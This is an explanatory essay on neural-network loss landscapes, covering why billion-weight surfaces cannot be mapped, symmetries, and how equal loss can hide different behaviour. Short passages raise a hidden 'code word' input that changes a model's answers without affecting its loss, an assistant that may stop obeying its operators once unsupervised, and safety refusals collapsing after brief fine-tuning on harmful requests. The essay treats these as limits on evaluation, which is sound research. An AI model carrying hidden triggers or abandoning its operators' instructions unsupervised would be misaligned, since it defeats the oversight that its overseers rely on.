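# Why the loss landscape of a billion-parameter network cannot be inspected directly, and how to judge what a trained model has learned

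## What the loss landscape is, and what it means to say a model has learned something

A neural network is a function that turns inputs into predictions using a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to improve the network's predictions on a dataset. The loss is the average prediction error on that dataset, and the loss landscape is the function that gives the loss for every possible setting of the weights. The word "landscape" comes from the case of two weights, where the weights are coordinates on a map, the loss is the height of the ground, and training is a walk downhill.

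Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights, so their loss landscapes have billions of coordinates and nobody can inspect one directly. People still make confident claims about what these models have learned, based on the shape of the landscape near a trained model, the loss itself, tests, or numbers inside the network. How far to trust a claim depends on its exact content and the kind of evidence for it.

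### A landscape with two weights

*Linear Regression*, a chapter of an online deep learning textbook, fits a straight line to three points: inputs 0, 1 and 2, with correct answers 1, 1 and 0. For an input x the model predicts w₁ + w₂x, so w₁ is the height at which the line starts and w₂ is its slope. Take the error on each point to be the squared difference between prediction and correct answer. The loss is the average of the three:

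L(w₁, w₂) = ⅓ [ (w₁ − 1)² + (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + (w₁ + 2w₂)² ]

(The textbook also halves each square, which lowers the whole surface without moving its lowest point.) With both weights at zero the model answers 0 to everything. It misses by 1, 1 and 0, and the loss is 2/3, or 0.67. The same arithmetic at twenty settings gives a crude relief map:

| | w₁ = 0 | w₁ = 0.5 | w₁ = 1 | w₁ = 1.5 | w₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
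| w₂ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.42 | 2.50 | 4.08 |
| w₂ = 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 2.00 |
| w₂ = −0.5 | 1.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| w₂ = −1 | 3.00 | 1.58 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The surface is a stretched bowl. Its valley runs diagonally, because a higher starting point and a steeper downward slope partly cancel out.

Gradient descent is the standard way to reduce the loss. *Calculus*, another chapter of the same textbook, defines the gradient as the list of partial derivatives, which give how fast the loss rises as each weight alone increases. Each step subtracts from every weight its partial derivative multiplied by a chosen number, the learning rate. At (0, 0) the gradient is (−1.33, −0.67), so with a learning rate of 0.3 the first step raises both weights, to (0.4, 0.2), and the loss falls from 0.67 to 0.39. The gradient there is (−0.13, 0.8), so the second step goes to (0.44,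 −0.04), where the loss is 0.27.

The first step moved the line's slope, w₂, the wrong way because the gradient describes only how the loss changes at the current point. The step took w₂ to +0.2, but its best value is −1/2. Further steps correct this and approach the bottom of the bowl at w₁ = 7/6, w₂ = −1/2. The loss there is 0.06 rather than zero because no straight line passes through all three points.

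### From three points to a large network

Nothing in the definition changes for a large network. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, write the loss as

L(θ) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

where θ is the list of all the weights, m is the number of examples, and ℓ is the error on one example with input xᵢ and correct answer yᵢ. The letter d stands for the number of weights. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text together with the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next, and the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The unit is the nat. A probability of one half costs 0.69 nats and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. *Rolling Ball Optimizer* (2025) gives the landscape its formal definition: the set of all pairs (θ, L(θ)). Every point of it is a complete model.

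The dataset and the architecture together determine the surface. The architecture is the fixed plan for how the network combines weights and inputs. In an example from *Linear Regression*, twenty points lie exactly on the line y = 2x until a typing error changes one answer in the dataset to 10,000, which moves the lowest point of the landscape from a slope of 2.00 to 22.88. Li and colleagues varied the architecture, plotting the surroundings of trained image classifiers with and without skip connections, which are shortcuts that carry a signal past some of the layers. For the same images, the surface around very deep networks was chaotic without skip connections and much smoother with them. A description of a model's landscape is incomplete unless it specifies the data, because training text and customer conversations give different surfaces over the same weights.

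Training a large network usually relies on an estimate of the gradient from a small random batch of examples, because computing it exactly would require a pass through the whole dataset at every step. These estimates make the path down the loss landscape jittery. The sequence of weight settings that training passes through is called the trajectory, and a saved copy of the weights at one moment is called a checkpoint.

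Training can be surprising even in a network with nine parameters. Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, trained one on the logical function XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. For about 70,000 passes through the data, the loss hovered around 0.25, the loss a network gets by always answering one half. Then it dropped abruptly. After the drop, the answers stayed right but the weights kept drifting until training ended, so two late checkpoints would give the same answers with different values for all nine parameters.

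### Four claims about a trained model

"The model has learned X" can mean at least four different things:

- **It predicts data like its training data well.** A network trained on simulated planetary orbits forecasts the positions of planets in new solar systems from the same simulator.
- **It contains a given piece of knowledge.** A language model has stored the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.
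- **It follows one rule and not another.** The orbit network computes gravitational forces, as Newton did, and doesn't merely continue ellipses, as Kepler did.
- **It will behave in a given way in a situation nobody has tried.** An assistant that obeyed its operators in every test will still obey them when it works for weeks without supervision.

Only the claim about prediction is about the loss, and we can check it by computing the loss on new examples from the same source as the training data. The other claims on the list are about the content the model has learned, and we can't tell from a low loss whether they are true.

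In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) asked 13 language models ten questions about each of 2,150 Wikipedia facts. They count a fact as *encoded* if the model usually supplies it when the prompt contains the original passage up to the missing name. They count it as *known* only if the model usually gets each of four questions right without the passage, two in the order of the source text and two in reverse (for the Oasis fact, "Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?"). GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Letting models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly.

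Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as "encoded" after one success but as "known" only after four. The effect of reasoning doesn't depend on these definitions. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning lets models give correct answers that they practically never reach without it, no matter how often they are asked. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a fact, while a right answer is better evidence that it has the fact, provided it could not have guessed. Calderon and colleagues chose their facts with guessing in mind.

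The claim about rules needs yet another kind of evidence, because two rules can give the same predictions on all the data at hand. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained the orbit network of the example, a transformer (the architecture that language models use). It predicted trajectories accurately, even in solar systems absent from its training data. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on the planet, using a small set of examples. If the network already computed forces, it should have needed little further training. Instead, its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them did not resemble Newton's law and changed from one slice of the data to another. The experiment shows that a network can predict orbits very well without having a usable law of gravity, though it measures only what the network carries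 over to a new task, which may not be everything it computes while predicting orbits.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to design choices, including how much of the past orbit the network received as input. Over short time steps, predicting the next position with Newton's law requires only the current position and the one before it. Given a long stretch of the orbit, their transformers fitted an ellipse to all the earlier points and continued the curve. When the researchers limited the input to the immediate past, the networks developed internal representations of force.

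The difference matters when something new happens, such as a collision that knocks the planet onto a different orbit halfway through the record. A network that works from the last two positions would soon predict correctly again, while one that fits a single ellipse to the whole record would mix the old orbit with the new. If no training orbit contains a collision, this record is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one of a kind that is absent from or very rare in the data used to measure the loss.

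Nobody has observed how a model behaves in an untried situation, so evidence for a claim about one has to include a reason to expect the observed behaviour to carry over. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that test performance can't supply that reason by itself, because many settings of the weights reach an equally low loss, and some of them solve the task in different ways and may behave differently outside the training data. They conclude that judging how a model will act in new contexts requires studying its internal structure. This is an argument in a position paper, and it leaves open how much of the structure one would have to know. Knowing the rule a model has learned helps only if the model still applies it in the new situation, and the orbit network's changing force laws suggest that it may not.

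### Weights, activations and outputs

Evidence of what a model has learned can come from its weights, its activations or its outputs. The weights are the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the network computes between receiving an input and producing an output, so they change with the input.

The XOR network is small enough to show all three. It has two hidden neurons, units between input and output. Each multiplies the two inputs by its weights, adds a constant, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1; that number is its activation. The output neuron does the same with the two activations. Yang and colleagues print five quite different sets of weights that solve the task. Running the four possible inputs through two of these sets gives:

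| Input | Set 1: hidden activations | Set 1: output | Set 2: hidden activations | Set 2: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.91, 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.02, 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 1, 0 | 0.02, 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.00, 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0, 1 | 0.02, 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.87, 0.00 | 0.98 |
| 1, 1 | 0.00, 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.03 |

The outputs are nearly identical and both losses are about 0.001, but the activations differ. In set 2, each hidden neuron responds to one of the two mixed inputs, and the output neuron adds them up. In set 1, one hidden neuron responds only when both inputs are 0, the other responds unless both are 1, and the output neuron subtracts the first from the second. The network has only nine weights, so one can work this out by hand from them alone.

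In larger models, evidence from outputs is the easiest to get, and often the only kind available to outsiders. It includes the text a model writes and the probabilities it assigns, which can disagree. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked 21 open models about grammar and word prediction and compared their replies with the probabilities they gave to the sentences. If a model had special access to its own knowledge, its replies should match its own probabilities better than those of a near-identical model. They did not, so asking a model what it knows is a poor substitute for measuring what it knows.

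Activations can carry information that the outputs don't. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open models. They paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranked the right answer higher. A simple classifier that used the models' activations beat every score built from output probabilities, by 40% on average, with margins from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. Calderon and colleagues suspect that a better prompt would get the models to express some of this hidden knowledge.

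*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that finding information in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Changing the activations and observing the effect on the output provides stronger evidence. The overview describes such an experiment on a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and altering that representation affected the network's behaviour.

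Researchers can examine a model's weights without running it on any inputs, but they have to know what to look for. Liu and colleagues took a checkpoint released by Vafa and colleagues and examined its table of embeddings, the lists of weights that represent each possible coordinate of a planet. If the network had a good map of space, some direction through that table would line up with the true coordinates. The best direction accounted for 86% of the variation, enough for a rough map, but a circular orbit appeared as a blurred cloud. Newton's law of gravitation depends on the distance between two bodies, which a network can hardly compute from such a poor map.

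## Why the whole landscape cannot be computed, and what a complete map would leave out

A language model with a billion weights is small by current standards, but its loss landscape is far too large to compute. The loss depends only on the model's outputs on one dataset, so even a complete map of the landscape would not show what a model does on other inputs.

### The cost of sampling the surface

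If each of d = 10⁹ weights could take only two values, one a little above its trained value and one a little below, there would be 2 to the power of a billion combinations, or about 10 to the power of 300 million. For comparison, the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

People can compute a slice of the landscape, which is the loss on a grid of points along a few chosen directions. A direction is a list of d numbers that specifies how much each weight changes. To estimate how much computation a slice takes, we need to know how much one evaluation of the loss takes. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token by the standard count, which JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives from a transformer's matrix multiplications. Training takes about six, because computing the gradient adds four. EleutherAI's *transformer math* gives the same figures and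 attributes them to papers from OpenAI and DeepMind that tested them experimentally.

Suppose each evaluation uses a million tokens. If the error on single tokens scatters by about 2 nats, and we treat the tokens as independent, the average is then accurate to about 0.002 nats, which is good enough for a plot. One evaluation costs 2 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ = 2×10¹⁵ operations. Training the same model on 10¹² tokens costs about 6×10²¹. With 100 grid points along each direction, the prices are:

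| Dimensions of the slice | Grid points | Operations | Compared with training the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10² | 2×10¹⁷ | 1/30,000 |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 2×10¹⁹ | 1/300 |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 2×10²¹ | 1/3 |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 2×10²³ | 33 times |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 2×10²⁵ | 3,300 times |
| 6 | 10¹² | 2×10²⁷ | 330,000 times |

Mapping a plane takes little compute, and a determined laboratory could map a three-dimensional block. Mapping six dimensions would take four times as many operations as training Grok 4, a large commercial model from 2025, for which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing budgets, gives a figure of 5×10²⁶. That would still leave 999,999,994 dimensions unexplored. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) calls the attempt to visualise such landscapes "difficult, perhaps even futile", because a plot has to squeeze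 all these dimensions into one or two.

Examining a single point takes much less computation than mapping the whole landscape. Computing a gradient takes three times as much computation as evaluating the loss once, but it gives the slope along all billion weights, so training can do without a map. Training on 10¹² tokens at a million tokens per step takes a million steps and therefore visits about a million points of the landscape.

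Even at a single point, the curvature of the loss is impractical to compute or store in full. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, with an entry for every pair of weights that gives how much the slope along one weight changes when the other moves. For a billion weights it has 10¹⁸ entries, which at two bytes each would fill 2 exabytes, or two million one-terabyte drives. The table is symmetric, so half of it is enough, but that is still an exabyte. Nudging one weight and recomputing the gradient gives one column, so the full table takes a billion gradients, about a thousand times the computation used in training. The methods that measure curvature in practice therefore never construct the full Hessian.

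### Why intuition from three dimensions fails

A few slices cannot show the overall shape of a billion-dimensional loss landscape the way a few photographs from different sides can show the shape of a hill, because two random directions in so many dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular.

To see why, let every coordinate of both directions be +1 or −1 at random. The cosine of the angle between them is then the average of d products, one for each weight, and each product is again +1 or −1 at random. Most of them cancel, and the average of d random signs has a typical size of 1/√d. In three dimensions that is 0.58, so random directions usually have a good deal in common. For d = 10⁹ it is about 3×10⁻⁵, and the angle differs from a right angle by about two thousandths of a degree. (Li and colleagues quote a slightly different formula, √(2/(πd)), because they take the average size of the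 cosine; it gives 2.5×10⁻⁵.)

A random slice is therefore nearly perpendicular to any particular direction of interest, such as the one in which training moved the weights. When Li and colleagues projected an image classifier's training path onto two random directions, they captured almost none of the motion.

A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. Most critical points may be nothing like the valley bottom where intuition suggests training stops. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of 5x² − y², which is level at (0, 0) but rises along x and falls along y. Such a point is called a saddle. In d dimensions, the Hessian's d eigenvalues are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions. A critical point is a minimum if all of them are positive and a saddle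 if some are positive and others negative.

beren, in an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats the signs of the curvatures as coin tosses. If each is positive with probability p, independently of the rest, then all of them are positive with probability pᵈ. For p = ½ that makes a quarter of the critical points minima in two dimensions and about one in a million in twenty. Even with p = 0.999999 the probability at a billion dimensions is about 10⁻⁴³⁴. beren calls the model extremely oversimplified, and it is, since the curvatures of a real network depend on one another.

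Dauphin and colleagues have a better argument, based on results from statistical physics about random surfaces. On these surfaces, the share of negative curvatures at a critical point grows with its height. High critical points are nearly always saddles, and the minima lie close to the lowest level. The researchers tested this on a small network with a single hidden layer, trained on shrunken images. At the critical points they found in its landscape, the share of negative curvatures also rose with height.

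That experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the usual search methods can stall where the gradient isn't zero, as Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) showed in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*. In their two-variable example, the only critical point is at x = −3, yet some searches settle near x = 1.4, where the slope is still about 3.3 but changes so little nearby that the method finds no way to reduce it. In a real network, the stalled points showed much the same relation between height and negative curvature as the earlier studies had reported, so those studies may not have found critical points. Frye and colleagues also cite theoretical work concluding that bad local minima exist in almost all network landscapes. This doesn't refute the picture of a landscape full of saddles, because bad minima could still be rare. For large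 networks, though, that picture is an expectation from theory that nobody has checked by counting critical points.

A saddle can look like a minimum on a plot because the curvature along a random direction is close to the average of all d curvatures. If 990 million of them equal +1 and 10 million equal −1, a random slice will almost always look like a bowl with a curvature of about 0.98, even though the loss falls along ten million mutually perpendicular directions. A stalled loss isn't reliable evidence of a minimum either, since the loss is often nearly flat around a saddle. The XOR network's loss, for instance, stalled for a long time and then dropped abruptly.

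### One function at many points

The landscape also contains every model many times over. Swapping the two hidden neurons of the XOR network, along with their weights, leaves its output the same for every input but reorders its list of weights, which moves it to a different point. A layer of h neurons has h! = h × (h − 1) × … × 1 orderings. As Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, each ordering puts an identical copy of the model somewhere else in the landscape, at the same height.

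A transformer with 24 layers of width 2,048 has about 1.2 billion weights. In the usual layout, each layer contains 8,192 interchangeable neurons, and the number of ways to order them has more than 28,000 digits. For all the layers together, the number of copies has about 684,000 digits. Mapping only one copy of each model would still save little work, because it would remove fewer than a million digits from a count of combinations that has more than 300 million digits.

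Rescaling weights also produces copies, but these form continuous families, unlike the separate copies produced by reordering. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Multiplying the input of such a neuron by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so dividing the next weight by 10 restores the original result. For example, a network with one neuron might output w₂ × ReLU(w₁x). The settings (2, 3) and (20, 0.3) for (w₁, w₂) both give 6x for positive x and zero otherwise. So does every other pair of positive weights whose product is 6, and these pairs form a curve of equal loss that extends to infinity.

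The landscape around the two settings differs, however. Raising w₂ by 1 at (2, 3) changes the output for x = 1 from 6 to 8, while the same increase at (20, 0.3) changes it from 6 to 26. The landscape looks much steeper at the second setting, although the model is the same. Comparing the steepness of two models therefore means little unless the comparison corrects for scale.

Language models have symmetries of this kind too, whether or not they use ReLU. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes one between the readout, the final table of weights that turns activations into a score for each token, and the normalisation step just before it. Doubling the scale of one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged, so the size of the readout weights has no meaning on its own. Attention, which lets a transformer combine information from different positions in a text, has far more symmetries.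 Zhao and colleagues note that in the original design, each attention head (one of several units that work in parallel) multiplies pairs of weight matrices together. One can multiply one matrix of a pair by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the other. The example transformer, with 32 heads of size 64 in each of its 24 layers, therefore has about 6 million independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the outputs.

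Nobody has a complete list of these equivalences for ReLU networks. Reordering and rescaling don't account for all of them. For example, a neuron whose input is never positive always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the network's output.

Two networks can even compute the same function with different activations. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied which pairs of inputs produce similar activations in networks with one hidden layer. Without changing the function, one can add a neuron that the output ignores, duplicate a neuron and split its outgoing weight between the copies, or rescale a neuron. With such changes, they built ReLU networks that compute exactly the same solution to XOR but have almost uncorrelated patterns of similarity. Some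 networks that compute different functions had highly correlated patterns. Under certain conditions, picking the version with the smallest weights removes the ambiguity, but training may not reach that version.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

Suppose size were no obstacle and someone knew the value of L at every θ. Let θ and θ′ be two models, and let f(x; θ) be the output of model θ on input x.

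1. If f(xᵢ; θ) = f(xᵢ; θ′) for every example i in the dataset, then ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) = ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ′) for every i, because the error on an example depends on the weights only through the output.
2. Averaging over the examples gives L(θ) = L(θ′), whatever the two models output on any input outside the dataset.

Two models at the same height may be impossible to tell apart even with the rest of the map. Suppose the model from the earlier example, which fits a line through three points, has a second input, z, with its own weight, so that it predicts w₁ + w₂x + w₃z. If z is 0 in all three examples, w₃ has no effect on the loss, and the surface is the same bowl at every value of w₃. A model at the bottom with w₃ = 0 and another at the bottom with w₃ = 100 have the same height and identical surroundings out to any distance, but their answers differ by 100 when z = 1. In a language model, z could stand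 for the presence of a code word that appears nowhere in the dataset.

The two models have different weights, and anyone who has those weights can run both models at z = 1. But that tests the models directly, and the map doesn't help. Zhao and colleagues use the term "data-dependent symmetry" for a change of weights that preserves the outputs on particular data but may not preserve them on other data, and they show how to construct such changes for ordinary two-layer networks.

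Large networks have much of this freedom. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), an introduction for mathematicians, cites a theorem that a two-layer network with 2n + k weights can fit any answers to n different inputs of k numbers each. Add 100 untried inputs with any answers you like, and 200 more weights are enough to fit those too. So for every choice of answers to the new inputs, there is a model that gives those answers and is still perfect on the old inputs. The theorem proves only that such models exist. Training does not pick among them at random, and the ones it finds usually predict well on fresh data from the same source. Why it finds those models, and what they do on data from elsewhere, are questions about the algorithm a network has learned. Levine concludes that these questions cannot be answered from the loss alone.

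The same gap exists for language models. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) consider text in which some number of a's is followed by an equal number of b's. The prompt "abaa" never occurs in such text, so the loss does not depend on whether a model continues it with enough b's to even out the counts. The researchers trained transformers that had equal loss but differed widely in how often they did this. No realistic dataset is large enough to close the gap. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, most of them gibberish, while the training text contains perhaps 10¹² or 10¹³ tokens.

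Rare inputs are almost as unconstrained as inputs that never occur. Say one token in a billion belongs to some unusual kind of request, and a model's loss on those tokens is 20 nats higher, so it gives the right continuation about one five-hundred-millionth of the probability it should. Its average loss rises by 2×10⁻⁸ nats, a hundred thousand times less than the sampling error in the slices described above. Reizinger and colleagues proved a similar result about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In a simplified model of text, they start with a model that gets the task right. For any tolerance, however small, and any sufficiently long prompt, they can construct a second model that gets the task wrong even though its average prediction error is within that tolerance of the first model's.

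Two models with equal loss can produce different outputs even on the data used to measure that loss. If one model gives the correct tokens in two examples probabilities of ½ and ⅛, and another gives both ¼, each model has an average loss of 1.39 nats.

The shape of the loss surface near a solution may still reveal something about the mechanism inside the network. The effect of changing a weight slightly depends on what the network uses that weight for, so even when two models have the same outputs on the data, the surface around them usually differs. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues place the geometry of the landscape between the patterns in the data and the structure that a network develops, and *The Loss Kernel* (2025) describes that geometry as often informative about both.

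The examples above limit what anyone can prove about how shape relates to function. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the shape but not the function, and changing w₃ does the opposite. Whether shape follows mechanism in trained networks has to be measured, and early measurements on billion-parameter models are mixed. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), the curvature of a model's components rose and fell nearly in step during training, with a median rank correlation of 0.91, but the effects of disabling those components were much less alike, at 0.47.

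## Plotting a slice of the landscape

The simplest way to look at the loss surface around a trained model is to plot a slice of it. Whoever makes the plot has to choose:

1. a centre θ*, usually the weights of the trained model;
2. one or two directions, δ and η;
3. a scale, meaning how far to go along the directions and in what steps;
4. a measure to plot as the height, such as the loss on some dataset or the share of wrong answers on a benchmark.

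The plot then shows f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη) on a grid of values of α and β. With only one direction, the term βη drops out and the surface becomes a curve.

Each of these choices can change the plot. At the bottom of the three-point landscape from the first section, the curvature is 0.56 along the valley floor and 4.77 straight across it, so anyone who wants that model to look flat can slice along the valley. Random directions prevent anyone from aiming the slice this way, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that people can keep drawing random directions until a plot looks appealing and then publish only that one. Readers therefore need to know how many directions the researchers tried.

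### Making steps comparable

The scale is the easiest choice to get wrong, because the same model can look steep or flat depending on the size of its weights, as the one-neuron network w₂ × ReLU(w₁x) did in the last section. Li and colleagues correct for this with filter normalisation. A filter is the group of weights that feeds one neuron. They draw a random direction and then rescale it filter by filter:

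δᵢⱼ ← (δᵢⱼ / ‖δᵢⱼ‖) × ‖θᵢⱼ‖

Here θᵢⱼ is filter j of layer i, δᵢⱼ is the part of the direction that changes this filter, and ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of their squares). A step of α = 0.1 now changes every filter by 10% of its length. In the one-neuron network each filter is a single weight, so a step that raises both weights moves (2, 3) to (2.2, 3.3) and the equivalent setting (20, 0.3) to (22, 0.33). The output for x = 1 rises from 6 to 7.26 in both cases.

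The main example in "Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" is VGG-9, a nine-layer image classifier. The researchers trained it once with batches of 128 images and once with batches of 8,192, then plotted the loss along the straight line through the two solutions. The small-batch solution sat in a wide valley and the large-batch solution in a narrow one. When they repeated the experiment with weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every update, the large-batch solution looked much flatter than the small-batch one. The small-batch network made fewer errors on new images both times, so the width of the valley in these plots had no consistent relation to performance.

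The reversal came from the size of the weights. With 50,000 training images, small batches give about 390 updates per pass through the data, and large batches give only six or seven. Without weight decay, the small-batch network ended up with larger weights than the large-batch network. With weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every update, it ended up with smaller ones because it was updated far more often. The size of these weights has little effect on what VGG-9 computes, because the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard spread. But a plot with fixed steps makes small weights look fragile, because the same step changes them proportionally more.

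With filter-normalised directions around each solution, most of the difference disappeared. The large-batch solutions still looked a little sharper and had higher test error. Normalising whole layers instead of filters worked less well, because one network looked flatter than another but had higher test error. The next section discusses whether flatness predicts performance in general.

Filter normalisation doesn't undo every rescaling, though. Multiplying the incoming weights of a single ReLU neuron by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but can change its filter-normalised slices. Each outgoing weight belongs to a different filter of the next layer, and the other weights in that filter stay the same, so the filter's length doesn't shrink by a factor of 10. The changes to attention matrices described in the last section can have the same effect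 on the slices.

### Basins and cliffs in language models

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) plotted slices of the loss landscapes of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with seven or eight billion weights. The height in their plots comes from benchmark scores, inverted so that lower is better. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, coding and the refusal of harmful requests, and each answer counts as right or wrong (or safe or unsafe).

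For a random slice, they draw a number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 for each weight, multiply it by α and add it to the weight. The typical change in a single weight is therefore α. The coding score of Qwen2.5-7B along one such line was:

| α | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

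The mathematics and general knowledge scores did not change up to α = 0.0015, and the safety score stayed perfect up to 0.001. Chen and colleagues call such a flat region a basin. Larger models have wider basins. A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights hardly has one, while the 32-billion version's is nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's.

They also used gradients to search for the direction of the same length that hurt the score most. Along that direction, every score had already fallen to its lowest level at the smallest step in the plot, so the sharp drop is closer to the starting point than the plot can resolve.

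Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further on new data, moves the weights in directions between these extremes. Along the direction from Qwen2.5-7B towards an official variant of it, the safety score behaved much as it does in random directions. After one pass over Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, the basin along the fine-tuning direction was narrower and had steeper sides. Ten steps of training on harmful requests gave a direction in which safety collapsed almost at once, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. A slice plotted for one ability can therefore look fine even when another ability collapses in the same direction.

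Chen and colleagues argue that random noise should do at least as much damage as ordinary fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is meant to improve a model and noise isn't. But their own measurements on a model with 127 million weights show that fine-tuning does more damage than noise over the same distance. Random noise with α = 0.035, a move of length about 390, raised the model's loss on web text from 3.05 to 7.41 nats. Fine-tuning on mathematical text raised it to 7.64 nats after a move of length 4.

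The basins also depend on the measure. When Chen and colleagues plotted a likelihood-based score for Qwen2.5-7B, the curve was smooth, with no flat floor or sudden edge. Part of the reason is that a right-or-wrong score can stay level while the loss climbs. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3, and always outputs whichever is more likely. Noise that shifts these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 raises the loss from 0.36 to 0.51 nats but doesn't change the answer. The output changes only when the right answer's probability drops below one half.

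Chen and colleagues think this threshold is only part of the explanation. They asked noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack into a government database, and the copies refused in different words, so the noise had changed some of the tokens without changing the decision. But this is only one request, and the noise was α = 0.01, far above the level at which the model should have stopped functioning, judging by the coding scores in the table. The scales in the paper seem inconsistent, so I would trust its comparisons between directions and between models more than any particular width.

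### Rougher slices of a similar model

Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, got a very different picture from Qwen3-8B. They plotted its loss on SST-2, a task of labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, along 100 random directions with 40 points each. The curves bend up and down irregularly and share no basin. For 8,000 random directions they also estimated the curvature from three losses:

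ĉ = [L(θ + εz) − 2L(θ) + L(θ − εz)] / ε²

Here z is +1 or −1 at random for each weight, and ε is 0.0001. The estimates ran from strongly negative to strongly positive, with sizes up to 10⁸. (The paper also prints a range of −40⁸ to 30⁸, which must be a slip. Multiplied by ε², −40⁸ is about −65,500 nats, and since a loss can't be negative, the model's own loss would have to exceed 32,000.)

A curvature of 10⁸ is large partly because the direction z is long. With eight billion entries of ±1, z has a length of about 90,000, and curvature grows with the square of that length. Along a direction of length 1, it would be about 0.01. Still, a curvature of 10⁸ means that changing each weight by only 0.0001 makes the combination of three losses above equal to one nat. If that curvature persisted, a change of 0.001 per weight would add 50 nats to the loss, yet Qwen2.5-7B kept its scores at that distance.

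The two sets of slices differ in several ways:

| | Chen and colleagues | Chaubard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B and others | Qwen3-8B |
| Height | Right-or-wrong benchmark scores | Loss on SST-2 |
| Data | Benchmark datasets | 256 examples for the curves, 128 for the curvatures |
| Change per weight | Points 0.0005 apart in the published scores | 0.0001 for the curvatures |

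The measure explains only part of the contrast. Right-or-wrong scores hide small changes in the loss, but the likelihood slice of Qwen2.5-7B was smooth too. Step size also matters, because points spaced 0.0005 apart can't trace a bump 0.0001 wide. The loss surface for a batch of 128 examples also differs from the average over a large dataset, and may be rougher.

Numerical precision is another possible cause. Chaubard and colleagues put the memory for a 30-billion-weight model at about 60 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, the numbers between 0.031 and 0.063 are 0.00024 apart. Adding 0.0001 to a weight in that range changes nothing, because the result rounds back to the old value. To reach the opposite side, their procedure then subtracts 0.0002, which rounds to 0.00024, so the weight ends up more than twice as far below its original value as intended.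 Adding 0.0001 at the end doesn't restore the original value.

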